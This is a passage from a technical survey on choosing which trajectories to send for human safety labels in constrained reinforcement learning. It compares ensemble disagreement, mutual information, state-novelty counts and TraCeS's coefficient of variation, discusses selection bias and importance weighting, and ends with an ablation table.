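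A common variant replaces the probabilities with votes. Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, count the fraction $q$ of predictors that favour one answer and use the variance $q(1-q)$, which peaks at 0.25 when the vote is evenly split. Rounding to votes can exaggerate disagreement. Suppose five predictors give probabilities of 0.49, 0.49, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51. They almost all agree that the two answers are equally likely, and the variance of their probabilities is only about 0.0001. But the votes split three to two, so their variance is 0.24, close to the maximum. Voting thus brings back the aleatoric uncertainty that an ensemble is supposed to exclude. This is partly a benefit for constraint learning, since a split vote also indicates that the trajectory lies near the estimated limit.

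*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* uses a stricter version of disagreement, in which a step needs a label whenever any two classifiers that fit all earlier labels differ on it.

The usual objection to ensembles is that $K$ estimators need $K$ rounds of training at every refit. Chirra and colleagues give this as their reason for seeking an alternative. The objection is weaker for the small networks used in this field. Low and colleagues found that running and retraining their estimator added 4.4% to computing time on one task and 4.0% on another. At that rate, five estimators would add roughly a fifth, and less if only one of them ran while the policy was collecting trajectories. The extra computing costs little compared with a person's time. The objection is much stronger for a reward model built on a large language model.

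A more serious weakness is that the estimators may not differ enough. Shin and colleagues found that starting their networks from different random weights produced sufficiently varied reward functions without resampling. But Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, cite several studies in which ensemble members converged to similar functions. When that happens, disagreement among the members understates the ensemble's uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues called their own rule a crude approximation and would have preferred to rank queries by the expected value of the information in the answer.

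### The information in a label

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) proposes a score closer to that ideal, the mutual information between the unknown label and the estimator's parameters. With an ensemble standing in for the range of plausible parameters, it is

$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k)$$

The first term is the entropy of the average prediction, which includes both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The second is the average entropy of the individual predictions. It represents the aleatoric part, because this uncertainty would remain even if we knew which estimator was right. The difference between the two terms is the epistemic part, which is large when the estimators make confident but conflicting predictions.

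Once the ensemble exists, computing $I$ takes no more work than computing $V$, and the two often produce similar rankings, but they differ when violations are rare. Suppose that on one trajectory half of the estimators predict a violation probability of 0 and the other half 0.10, while on a second trajectory half predict 0.45 and half 0.55. The variance is 0.0025 in both cases, but the mutual information is 0.052 bits in the first and 0.007 in the second. A rejection of the first trajectory would refute the estimators that predicted 0, whereas neither label on the second would do much to distinguish the estimators. Mutual information therefore gives more weight to disagreements about whether a small risk exists at all, which suits a constraint with little tolerance for violations.

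### Novelty: counting states without labels

RLSF dispenses with the estimator's predictions. Chirra and colleagues reasoned that an estimator is most likely to err on states that its training data did not contain, so they count how often each state has appeared in labelled trajectories. Since two real-valued states are almost never identical, they first convert each state $s$ into a short binary code:

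$$\phi(s)=\operatorname{sgn}(As)$$

$A$ is a matrix of random numbers with one row per bit. Each row defines a random plane, and its bit records which side of that plane the state is on. The chance that a given bit differs between two states equals the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. Two states 10 degrees apart have the same 16-bit code about 40% of the time, but the same 64-bit code only about 3% of the time. With more bits, a smaller difference is usually enough for a state to count as new.

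Let $d(\phi(s))$ be the number of times a code has occurred in labelled data. A state is novel if its count is zero, and a trajectory is novel if it contains at least $e$ such states:

$$N(\tau)=\big|\{t: d(\phi(s_t))=0\}\big|,\qquad \tau \text{ is novel if } N(\tau)\ge e$$

The pseudocode in the RLSF paper gives the condition as a count above zero, which would select familiar trajectories, but the paper's text states the rule as above. The computation takes a matrix product and a table lookup per state, with no extra training.

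Chirra and colleagues tested the premise that the estimator is less accurate on novel trajectories. They sorted newly collected trajectories into novel and familiar ones and measured the estimator's accuracy on each group. Accuracy was lower on the novel group. The test covered three training runs, and it measured accuracy against the label that each step inherits from its segment, which can be wrong for safe steps. The result supports the premise, but it does not establish how much of the error a label would remove.

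The count also has limitations. A state's code depends only on the direction of its vector, so doubling every reading in a familiar state produces another state that counts as familiar. The count also leaves out actions, because Chirra and colleagues found that including them hurt performance. Most importantly, the count does not depend on what the labels showed. In the earlier example of twenty driving segments, the car braked 50 times and the estimator still wrongly assigned braking a cost. The states in which it braked are no longer novel, so choosing segments by this score would not collect the labels that could correct the mistake.

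### Three trajectories and five estimators

A small example makes the differences concrete. Five estimators have learned from the same labelled drives and now score three new ones.

Drive A contains a close pass of the kind that passengers accept about half the time. The labelled data include many such passes, and all five estimators predict a violation probability of 0.5. Drive B contains an overtaking manoeuvre that resembles a few accepted drives in some ways and a few rejected drives in others. The estimators predict 0.05, 0.05, 0.5, 0.95 and 0.95. Drive C is a slow drive in lane on ice. No labelled drive was on ice, and slow driving in lane was always acceptable on dry roads, so all five estimators predict 0.02.

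| | Drive A | Drive B | Drive C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Entropy of the average (bits) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Ensemble variance | 0 | 0.162 | 0 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0 | 0.57 | 0 |
| States with a count of zero | None | None | Many |

Entropy is the same for A and B, although another label on A would give the estimators almost no new information. Variance and mutual information are both higher for B. Of the 1 bit of entropy on B, 0.57 bits come from disagreement between the estimators and 0.43 bits from uncertainty within each one.

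Only novelty selects C. Suppose the car slid on a bend during C and any passenger would reject the drive. The estimators' predictions for C are then wrong, but they agree with each other and are far from 0.5. Every score based on those predictions ranks C last, so nobody labels it and the error remains. Resampling the labels does not help, because the labelled drives were all on dry roads and C was on ice.

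Real ensembles do better than this on some unfamiliar inputs, since networks with different starting weights can extrapolate differently. Keller and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm whose policy turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They altered what the robot perceived at the start of a task, then measured how well the disagreement between two separately trained policies distinguished altered observations from unaltered ones from the same task. They used the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen altered observation produces more disagreement than a randomly chosen unaltered one, so 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 1.00 when the wrist camera was blacked out, but only 0.69 when the target object had moved by 10 cm and 0.59 when it had turned by 90 degrees. The average over 17 kinds of alteration was 0.80. An ensemble might therefore pick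 out drive C, but it is not guaranteed to.

Novelty works only if the recorded state contains something that differs on ice, such as road temperature or wheel slip. If the state contains only position and speed, drive C has the same codes as a drive on a dry road, and novelty misses it too.

A novel trajectory can also be harmless. Keller and colleagues found that mild noise in the robot's camera images raised the novelty-type scores they tested, with no observed loss of success. One of those scores detected some alterations almost perfectly, including some that lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points and others that caused complete failure. Novelty indicates where an estimator lacks data, but a labeller who selects trajectories by novelty will use some of the labels on differences that don't affect safety.

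### What the coefficient of variation measures

The TraCeS score uses neither an ensemble nor a count. It uses the log-normal distribution from which TraCeS draws each step's surrogate cost, which has mean $m_t=\exp(\mu_t+\sigma_t^2/2)$ and variance $m_t^2(e^{\sigma_t^2}-1)$. The draws at different steps are independent, so the variances add. Low and colleagues score a trajectory by the coefficient of variation (CV) of its total surrogate cost, the standard deviation divided by the mean:

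$$\mathrm{CV}(\tau)=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_t m_t^2\,(e^{\sigma_t^2}-1)}}{\sum_t m_t}$$

The estimator already produces $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$, so the score takes almost no extra computation. Low and colleagues state that it measures dispersion and is not an ensemble-style estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The formula confirms this, since it holds the estimator's parameters fixed and the only randomness left is the noise that TraCeS adds when it draws the costs. The score therefore does not reflect whether other parameters would fit the labels equally well.

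Two further properties follow from the formula, although Low and colleagues do not derive them. The score depends heavily on how the cost is spread over the steps. If every step has the same $\sigma$, the formula simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CV}=\frac{\sqrt{e^{\sigma^2}-1}}{\sqrt{n}},\qquad n=\frac{\big(\sum_t m_t\big)^2}{\sum_t m_t^2}$$

where $n$ is the effective number of steps that share the cost. Take $\sigma=1$. If 100 steps have equal mean costs, then $n=100$ and the CV is about 0.13. If one step accounts for practically all of the cost, then $n=1$ and the CV is about 1.31. The estimator is equally unsure about each step in both cases, and yet the second trajectory scores ten times higher, because independent errors partly cancel when many steps contribute. For the same reason, a run of 1,000 equal steps scores only 0.04.

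A high CV therefore often means that a few steps dominate. This may be useful because a sudden violation concentrates cost in a few steps, and the learned costs in TraCeS tend to peak around the point where the true total passes the limit. But an otherwise faultless drive with one slight wobble also has its cost concentrated in a few steps.

The other property is that the overall level of cost drops out. Multiply every step's cost by the same constant, and the standard deviation and the mean both grow by that factor, so their ratio stays the same. The four-step drive from the previous section illustrates the effect. Let its mean step costs be 0.01, 0.05, 1.20 and 0.02, with $\sigma=0.4$ throughout:

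| Step costs multiplied by | Mean total cost | Probability of no violation at that cost | Entropy (bits) | Standard deviation of the predicted probability | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.53 | about 0.04 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 0.28 | 0.85 | about 0.13 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 3.84 | 0.02 | 0.15 | about 0.05 | 0.39 |

The CV is the same for a drive that the labeller will probably accept, one that could go either way and one that the labeller will almost certainly reject. (The calculation ignores the cap of 7 on each step's cost, which would matter only for much larger costs.) A constraint estimator needs labels for drives near the limit, and the CV does not favour them. The standard deviation alone would be no better, because it grows with cost and would favour clear violations. The spread of the predicted probability, however, is greatest for drives that could go either way,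 and TraCeS could estimate it from the same draws.

Low and colleagues plot the predicted probabilities against the true cost and find the most scatter near the limit. This does not contradict the calculation, because their plots show how predictions differ between trajectories with the same true cost, whereas the CV describes the spread of possible totals for one trajectory.

### Whether training ties the spread to missing data

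The CV could still indirectly indicate epistemic uncertainty if training made $\sigma_t$ large where labels are scarce. Whether training does this depends on the loss. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, studied models that output a distribution of probabilities instead of a single one, whose width is meant to express how little the model knows. One way to train such a model is to average an ordinary loss over the distribution. Bengs and colleagues show that this average loss favours narrower distributions, however little data the model has.

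Suppose a model predicts 0.5 every time. Its cross-entropy loss is $-\ln 0.5=0.69$ for either label. A second model represents uncertainty by predicting 0.2 half of the time and 0.8 the other half. Its average prediction is also 0.5, but its average loss is higher, at $-\tfrac12(\ln 0.2+\ln 0.8)=0.92$ for either label. Training therefore pushes the second model towards the first. In Bengs and colleagues' coin-tossing example, training leaves the model with no uncertainty about the coin's bias, regardless of the number of tosses.

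TraCeS trains in this way, because it computes its cross-entropy loss from randomly drawn step costs and so, over many updates, minimises the average loss over draws. By the same argument, a wider spread around a given average probability raises the loss on every labelled trajectory. No term in the loss makes the spread grow where labels are missing. The loss does not constrain $\sigma_t$ on unfamiliar trajectories, so its value there is whatever the network extrapolates.

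$\sigma_t$ might be large on novel trajectories by accident, because training narrows the spread on familiar trajectories and may leave it wide elsewhere. Keller and colleagues observed a similar accidental link in a related score, the entropy of a single policy's actions, which by design cannot represent epistemic uncertainty. Before the policy received any new demonstrations, the score ranked tasks roughly by how few demonstrations they had, with a rank correlation of 0.64. After ten rounds, when every task had some demonstrations, the correlation had dropped to 0.21, while the correlation for the disagreement between two policies was still 0.82. Any such link in TraCeS could also fade as labels accumulate. Comparing $\sigma_t$ on novel and familiar trajectories during training would show whether the link exists and lasts, but Low and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

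Bengs and colleagues discuss a known remedy, which is to add a penalty for moving away from a wide prior distribution chosen in advance. With the right loss, this amounts to Bayesian inference, so the spread stays wide until there are enough labels to outweigh the prior. The drawback is that someone has to choose the prior, and the choice affects the scores most where data are scarcest.

### Cheaper epistemic estimates

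Researchers have recently tried to get the benefits of an ensemble without training several complete networks. Most of this work concerns reward models, which are larger than the estimators in RLSF or TraCeS.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) passes each prompt and answer through a language model with fixed weights, and trains only an ensemble of small networks on top of it. The standard deviation of the small networks' outputs measures epistemic uncertainty. Because they all share the language model, it runs only once per prompt-answer pair, however many small networks there are.

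*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) estimates uncertainty from a single trained network. It uses a Laplace approximation, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their best values. If the loss rises only slowly, many other weights would fit the labels almost as well, so the weights are more uncertain. If $\mathcal H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, the plausible weights approximately follow a normal distribution with covariance $\mathcal H^{-1}$. The score of a candidate with last-layer features $h$ then has variance $h^\top \mathcal H^{-1}h$, which is large if $h$ points in a direction that the labelled examples rarely covered. The matrix for a whole language model would be too large to compute, so Cercola and colleagues compute it only for the final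 layer, which has about 512 weights.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, keep uncertainty about the whole network but restrict it to a few directions. They first train the network briefly on a small labelled set, record how its weights move and extract the main directions of movement. Every plausible set of weights is then

$$\theta=Bz+\theta_*$$

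where $\theta_*$ is the result of the brief training, the columns of $B$ are the chosen directions and $z$ is a short vector. They maintain a normal distribution over $z$ and update it after each new label with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. For a network of 100,000 weights, a full covariance matrix has ten billion entries, but with 100 directions it has only 10,000. Drawing many values of $z$ yields as many reward models as the variance or the mutual information requires. An ensemble, by contrast, retrains every member on all the labels collected so far. On simulated control tasks, the method matched or exceeded four alternatives in label efficiency and calibration, and ran much faster.

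Keller and colleagues go further and drop the predictions altogether. Their score is a continuous counterpart of the RLSF count, computed on the features that a trained policy already produces. Let $z$ now be the features of a new observation, $Z$ those of the training observations, and $k$ a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 with distance:

$$u(z)=1-k(z,Z)\,\big(K_{ZZ}+\lambda I\big)^{-1}k(Z,z),\qquad k(z,z')=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert z-z'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\Big)$$

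$K_{ZZ}$ contains the similarities between training observations, $\ell$ sets the distance scale and $\lambda$ is a small constant. With a single training observation, $u$ is close to 0 at that observation, about 0.63 at a distance of $\ell$ and 0.98 at $2\ell$. Neither $u$ nor the RLSF count depends on outcomes. Under the count, a code changes from novel to familiar after one visit, whereas $u$ declines gradually as data accumulate nearby.

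Keller and colleagues used the score to choose which demonstrations a robot policy should receive next. The faster of their two versions took about one GPU-minute per round. Measuring disagreement between two policies took about 44, mostly to train the second policy. The two methods produced policies that succeeded about equally often, although three training runs are too few to establish that the methods are equivalent. The researchers also ranked tasks by the number of demonstrations alone. This count predicted the policy's success on a task at least as well as any of the uncertainty scores. Much of what an elaborate score measures may therefore be how well the demonstrations cover each task, at least when the candidates come from clearly distinct tasks.

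The choice of uncertainty method may matter less than how the model is built. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares common uncertainty methods for reward models on accuracy and calibration, and finds that the model's size and initialisation had the greatest effect. This is consistent with Bengs and colleagues' point that data contain no true value of epistemic uncertainty to check a score against, and that the score always depends partly on what the model could have learned and the assumptions built into it at the start.

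All methods that work on a network's internal features can recognise an unfamiliar input only if the network gives it unfamiliar features, a weakness Keller and colleagues acknowledge in their own method. A robot policy built on a large vision-language model has rich features, but the recurrent network in TraCeS has two layers with only four hidden units each, and it learns to retain what predicts the labels. If it has trained only on dry roads, where temperature never affected a label, nothing in its training leads it to retain the temperature, and it may give a drive on ice the same features as any other slow drive.

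## From an uncertainty score to a set of labelled trajectories

An uncertainty score ranks candidate trajectories, but a method also needs rules for how many to label, how large a pool to rank, and how to spread the labels over training. The resulting set differs from a random sample, which affects what an estimator can learn from the labels and what they can be used to measure.

### Pools and cutoffs

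TraCeS collects new trajectories in a temporary pool. When the pool is full, TraCeS scores them, sends those with the highest coefficient of variation (CV) to the labeller and empties the pool, so each trajectory has one chance of selection. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning rewards from preference queries, keeps all past experience instead. For each round of queries, it draws a random batch of pairs from that experience, scores them by ensemble variance or entropy, and chooses from the batch.

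The ratio of pool size to number of labels determines how selective a rule is. Labelling 100 candidates out of 1,000 selects the top tenth, while labelling 100 out of 110 is close to random sampling whatever the score. A larger pool is not always better, because its top-ranked trajectories also include some that score highly for unhelpful reasons, such as sensor glitches.

Labelling a fixed number of trajectories per round uses up labels even when the estimator's uncertainty is low for every candidate. Labelling only trajectories whose uncertainty exceeds a cutoff avoids this but makes the total hard to predict. Low and colleagues combine the two, labelling the highest-ranked trajectories that also exceed a cutoff, and retrain once at least 20 new labels have accumulated. The totals ranged from about 2,600 labelled trajectories on one task to 8,800 on another, in which a simulated car drives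 between two boundaries. Training on the car task lasted two million steps in episodes of at most 200 steps, which makes at least 10,000 trajectories. The rule may therefore have selected almost nine in ten of them, too many for the ranking to matter much.

A single CV cutoff also cannot work for tasks of different lengths, because the CV falls as the cost is spread over more steps. With $\sigma=1$, a cutoff of 0.1 would select a trajectory of 100 equally costly steps but reject one of 1,000.

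### Near-duplicates in a batch

Trajectories from the same policy resemble each other and get similar scores. If 30 rollouts in a pool contain the same unfamiliar overtaking manoeuvre, all 30 may be at the top of the ranking. A few labels would probably be enough for the whole group, but the program computed the scores before it received any labels, so the remaining rollouts keep their high ranking. Refitting the estimator after every label would solve this, but the labeller would have to wait each time.

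Coverage methods spread the batch out instead. A common version repeatedly picks the candidate farthest from everything already labelled or picked. Suppose the only labelled trajectory has a feature value of 0, and the candidates have values of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.50 and 0.90. The method picks 0.90, then 0.50, and only then one of the three close together. Distance alone does not show whether a difference matters for safety, so a sensible compromise is to shortlist candidates by score and then spread the labels over the shortlist.

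RLSF removes near-duplicates as a side effect. In the pseudocode by Chirra and colleagues, the program checks trajectories one at a time and updates its counts as soon as the labeller has judged one. A near-copy later in the same round contains few new states, so the program skips it.

Linear models allow a more exact solution, which Lindner and colleagues use. They describe each option (a controller for a car, say) by a vector of features $x$ and assume that its constraint value is a weighted sum of those features. The uncertainty about an option is then proportional to

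$$\lVert x\rVert^2_{A^{-1}}=x^\top A^{-1}x,\qquad A=\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$$

where the $x_i$ are the options queried so far. The labels do not appear in this formula. The algorithm can therefore work out in advance how much each query would reduce the uncertainty about every other option, and plan a whole batch before asking anything. Neural networks have this property only approximately.

### Fixed and falling schedules

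Chirra and colleagues say the usual practice is to first set a schedule of how many labels each round gets, then choose that many trajectories. They compared a uniform schedule with one in which the number of labels in round $t$ is proportional to $1/t$. With 2,000 labels and 40 rounds, the uniform schedule gives each round 50 labels. The decreasing schedule gives about 467 to the first round, 47 to the tenth and 12 to the last, and the first ten rounds use 68% of the budget.

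An early label informs every later update, which favours a falling schedule. In their tests, the falling schedule did better than the uniform one. But the final policy may depend on situations it reaches only late in training, when few labels remain.

Novelty sampling needs no schedule because fewer trajectories qualify for labelling as the labelled data grow. RLSF labels every trajectory with enough new states. Each labelled trajectory uses up at least one new binary code, and the number of codes is finite (65,536 for 16 bits), so the labelling rate must eventually fall. Chirra and colleagues observed this decline during training, and the average total ranged from about 650 to 7,900 labelled trajectories across environments. However, users can't set the labelling budget directly. When Low and colleagues limited TraCeS to 1,000 labelled trajectories, they found no straightforward way to impose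 the same limit on RLSF.

A cap on the number of labels can also distort the labelling schedule. Without a cap, TraCeS labelled about 4,700 trajectories on a task with a four-legged robot. If it selected trajectories at an even pace, it would reach a cap of 1,000 labels about a fifth of the way through training. Low and colleagues do not report how the capped labels were spread over time.

### How a selected set differs from a random sample

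Suppose a policy produces 1,000 rollouts, of which 50 violate the constraint, and the budget is 100 labels. A good uncertainty score might find 40 of the violations:

| Set | Rollouts | Violations | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Random sample | 100 | about 5 | about 5% |
| Selected by score | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Left unlabelled by the score | 900 | 10 | 1.1% |

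The selected set is much better than a random sample for learning what violations look like. If there are several kinds of violation, such as tailgating, cutting in and running off the road, a random sample may contain only one or two examples of each, or none. But the violation rate in the selected set is eight times the true rate, and the rate among the trajectories left out is far below the true rate.

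In TraCeS, the solver adjusts the Lagrange multiplier using the estimated costs of all current rollouts, labelled or not, so the false rate can harm the solver only through its effect on the estimator.

Ordinary error bars are also invalid when each query depends on earlier answers. Lindner and colleagues use confidence intervals that are valid only if the queries are fixed before any answers arrive. Intervals without this requirement are wider by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of features. Their main algorithm avoids the wider intervals by fixing the queries for a whole round and discarding the data from earlier rounds. A second version keeps all the data and uses the wider intervals. It needed more queries than the main algorithm until the researchers narrowed its intervals by hand, and the guarantee then no longer held.

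### When the bias harms the estimator

Let $y$ be the label of trajectory $\tau$. A rule that chooses trajectories by their states and actions, without access to their labels, leaves the probability of each label unchanged:

$$P(y\mid\tau,\ \text{selected})=P(y\mid\tau)$$

If passengers would reject 30% of drives of a certain kind, they reject 30% of the selected ones too. Selection changes how many drives of that kind are in the data. An estimator flexible enough to represent the true probability for every kind of drive can therefore learn it from the selected set, provided the set contains enough of each kind. (The equation fails if the choice depends on the outcome, for instance if passengers report only the drives they disliked.)

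A less flexible estimator may be unable to fit every label, and selection then affects which errors it makes. Suppose all 1,000 drives reach 80 km/h, which is acceptable on the 900 straight roads but not on the 100 bends, and the estimator can represent only one speed limit for all roads. A random sample of 100 labels contains about 90 straight roads, so the best fit accepts 80 km/h and is wrong on 10% of the pool. If selection favours bends and the 100 labels include 70 of them, the best fit rejects 80 km/h. It is then right on 70% of its training data but wrong on 90% of the pool, although every label is correct. An estimator with a separate limit for bends would get both road types right from either set of labels.

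RLSF has this problem even with a perfectly flexible classifier, because it trains on single steps that inherit the labels of their segments. A rule selects a segment based on all of its steps, so selection changes how often a harmless step is labelled "unsafe", as with cruising in the earlier example. TraCeS fits the label to the whole trajectory or prefix, so the equation above holds for it.

### Weighting the labels

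Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, correct the bias by giving more weight to labels that the rule was unlikely to choose. The average loss over selected examples is a biased estimate of the average over the pool, and minimising it optimises the wrong objective. If the pool contains $N$ candidates, the budget is $M$ labels, and the rule picked the $m$-th example with probability $q_m$, they multiply its loss by

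$$v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right)$$

Under random sampling $q_m=1/(N-m+1)$, so every weight is 1. With $N=1{,}000$ and $M=100$, the first example gets a weight of about 0.19 if it was ten times likelier to be picked than under random sampling, and 9.1 if it was ten times less likely. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the weighted average is an unbiased estimate for any fixed model, as long as every unlabelled candidate has a probability above zero at each pick.

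Selecting from the top of a ranking violates that condition. In the example of 1,000 rollouts, the bottom 900 had no chance of being selected. The 100 labels would be the same whether the other 900 contained no violations or 300, so no weighting of the labels can recover the true violation rate. TraCeS and RLSF both select deterministically once they have computed their scores, and neither weights its labels.

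The remedy is to add some randomness. Farquhar and colleagues suggest turning scores into selection probabilities, or picking at random with a small probability and by score otherwise. For the 1,000 rollouts, a simplified version would label 80 chosen at random from the 100 highest-scoring rollouts and 20 from the other 900. Each label then represents 1.25 rollouts in the top group and 45 in the rest. On average, the labels include 32 violations from the top group and 0.22 from the rest, so the estimate averages $32\times1.25+0.22\times45\approx50$ violations, the correct total.

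This estimate of the violation rate has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points, the same as for 100 purely random labels, and the set contains about 32 violations instead of five. But the errors are skewed, because in about 80% of cases the 20 labels contain no violation and the estimate is near 4%, while a single violation among them raises it to about 8.5%.

An unbiased loss does not always produce a better model. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, weighting improved linear regression, whose few parameters could not fit the curved data everywhere, but slightly worsened a neural network with about 80,000 parameters that classified handwritten digits. They explain that two errors partly cancel in the large network. It fits its training data too closely, which makes its training loss too low, while training on hard examples raises the loss. Weighting removes only the second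 error and leaves the first uncorrected.

Weighting could help or hurt a constraint estimator. The one in TraCeS is small, which favours weighting, but it trains on limited data, which counts against it. Farquhar and colleagues expect the correction to have more effect when classes are very unequal in size, as they are when few trajectories violate the constraint. Another reason to try weighting in RLSF is that it could restore the pool's proportions of accepted and rejected segments.

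### Why measurement needs a random holdout

Checking the estimator requires a random holdout, whatever data it trains on. This is a set of trajectories drawn at random from the current policy, labelled, and kept out of training. A set drawn with known, non-zero probabilities also works if the results are weighted to correct for those probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues recommend weighting more readily for evaluation than for training, because a model that is no longer being trained cannot overfit the test labels.

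Accuracy on a selected set is misleading. In the example, an estimator that accepts every trajectory classifies 95% of the pool correctly but only 60% of the selected set. Even the 95% figure doesn't show that the estimator misses every violation, so missed violations and false alarms should be measured separately on the holdout. That takes many labels when violations are rare, since only about five in 100 random trajectories contain one.

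The policy's violation rate is easier to measure. If at most 10% of trajectories may be unacceptable, 29 random trajectories without a violation are enough to show with 95% confidence that the policy complies. A 1% limit requires 299. Five violations in 100 trajectories would not quite show compliance even with a 10% limit, because a 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%.

A holdout set also becomes less representative as the policy changes, because its trajectories came from an earlier policy. Low and colleagues report that their pretrained estimators were 89% to 97% accurate on held-out labels, but they measured this before the policy started to learn. They later tested each final policy on 100 new trajectories, using true costs supplied by the simulator. When a human provides the labels, each one used for the holdout set leaves one fewer for training.

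### Uncertainty that could change the policy

An estimator can be very unsure about a trajectory that is irrelevant to which policy is best. Lindner (2023) argues in *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that active learning methods from supervised learning therefore fit reinforcement learning poorly, because the goal is a good policy and an accurate model matters only as far as it helps to find one.

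The quantity to maximise is the value of information, the expected improvement in the best available choice once the label is known. Suppose an engineer has four controllers for a car, will use only one known to be acceptable, and can settle the status of any of them with one label:

| Controller | Reward | Probability that it is acceptable | Entropy (bits) | Value of a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
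| A | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 14 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |
| C | 6 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| D | 20 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 |

Entropy ranks B and C equally and puts D below them. But a label for C has no value, because the engineer would still prefer A even if C turned out to be acceptable. Computing this value for every possible set of trajectories is intractable, as Chirra and colleagues note, and each label would require working out the policy the learner would reach afterwards.

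Lindner and colleagues make the problem tractable by assuming a finite list of options with known rewards and a linear constraint. They prove that the number of queries needed to identify the best permitted option with an error probability of at most $\delta$ is on average at least

$$2\log\!\Big(\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}\Big)\ \max_{x:\ R(x)\ge R(x^*)}\ \frac{\lVert x\rVert^2_{A_\lambda^{-1}}}{(\phi^\top x)^2}$$

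Here $R(x)$ is the reward of option $x$, $x^*$ is the best permitted option, and $\phi^\top x$ is the distance of $x$ from the limit. $A_\lambda$ is the earlier matrix $A$, averaged over options with each weighted by its share of the queries. The maximum covers only options with at least as much reward as $x^*$, so the bound doesn't depend on whether worse options are permitted. It grows with the inverse square of the distance. If only one option is in doubt, all queries go to it, and the noise has standard deviation 1, the bound for $\delta=0.05$ is about 17 queries at a distance of 0.5 and 424 at a distance of 0.1.

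Their algorithm cannot use this formula directly, because $x^*$ and $\phi$ are unknown. Instead, it uses confidence intervals to find which options might still be the best acceptable one, then chooses queries that reduce uncertainty about those options. In the table, it would drop C and continue with B and D. In the worst case, when a query about one option reveals nothing about any other, focusing on these options gives no advantage over reducing uncertainty evenly across all options.

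Lindner and colleagues also tried querying the highest-reward option among those already known to be acceptable. This was particularly inefficient in a simple test and got stuck in the other environments, because it never tested options on the other side of the limit. Querying the highest-reward option among the uncertain ones worked better, but still needed more queries than their own rule. In the driving simulator, their rule needed about 100,000 yes-or-no answers with guaranteed confidence intervals. Narrower intervals, tuned by hand, reduced this to about 1,000 and still led to the correct controller in their tests.

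A policy in training is not one of a short list of options. Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, come closer to that setting, although they study rewards. They start from recorded transitions without rewards, reveal the rewards at a limited number of states, set the unknown ones to zero and train a policy on the result. The value of labelling state $s$, given the set $S$ already labelled, is the improvement in the trained policy's true performance $J$:

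$$\Delta(s\mid S)=J\big(\pi_{S\cup\{s\}}\big)-J\big(\pi_S\big)$$

Finding the best five of 50 states by exhaustive search means training and evaluating 2,118,760 policies. Adding the best single state at each step takes 240 policies and was close to optimal in many of the cases tested. Both searches need an evaluator that measures true performance, which a learner with scarce labels lacks, so they are more useful for finding out which labels matter than for choosing them in practice. The valuable labels guided the policy along the best trajectories or helped it recover after leaving them. Labelling the most visited states can miss the labels that help with recovery. Uniform sampling of states was surprisingly effective in some environments because it reached rarely visited ones.

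Neither RLSF nor TraCeS uses reward to select trajectories, so both may use labels on a car that crawls along the hard shoulder even after training has found a faster, acceptable way to drive. But dropping all low-reward trajectories would also exclude those in which a car recovers from a skid, and the policy needs to learn which recoveries are acceptable. Assigning zero to unlabelled states also has a different effect when the learned signal is a constraint, because a cost of zero marks a state as safe, whereas a reward of zero may only make it unattractive.

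## Selection by uncertainty compared with random sampling: the experiments

Selecting trajectories by uncertainty is worthwhile only if it leads to a better policy than random sampling with the same number of labels. Few experiments have tested this for constraints, but more have tested it for rewards, with mixed results.

### Constraints: the TraCeS ablation

Low and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one component of a method and keeps the rest, on the selection rule in TraCeS. One version selected the trajectories with the highest CV for labelling, and the other selected a random subset. Both used 1,000 labelled trajectories per run. They trained each version eight times on each of 12 simulated tasks, with a cost limit of 25. In the Circle tasks, a point or a car circles inside boundaries. In the Run tasks, a robot or vehicle moves down an avenue between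 boundaries. In the other four tasks, a robot runs under a speed limit. The table gives averages, with standard deviations between runs in brackets.

| Task | Reward, random | Reward, CV | Cost, random | Cost, CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 40.1 (3.3) | 41.4 (1.4) | 17.0 (8.9) | 23.6 (12.1) |
| PointCircle2 | 40.8 (1.0) | 39.5 (2.5) | 17.0 (9.3) | 22.1 (17.7) |
| CarCircle1 | 15.3 (1.1) | 15.8 (1.0) | 15.3 (7.7) | 13.3 (12.5) |
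| CarCircle2 | 14.3 (1.1) | 15.1 (1.1) | 14.8 (7.2) | 22.6 (17.6) |
| Ant | 2,498 (137) | 2,522 (150) | 20.1 (4.5) | 16.3 (4.7) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,152 (301) | 2,086 (423) | 22.4 (5.4) | 21.3 (2.6) |
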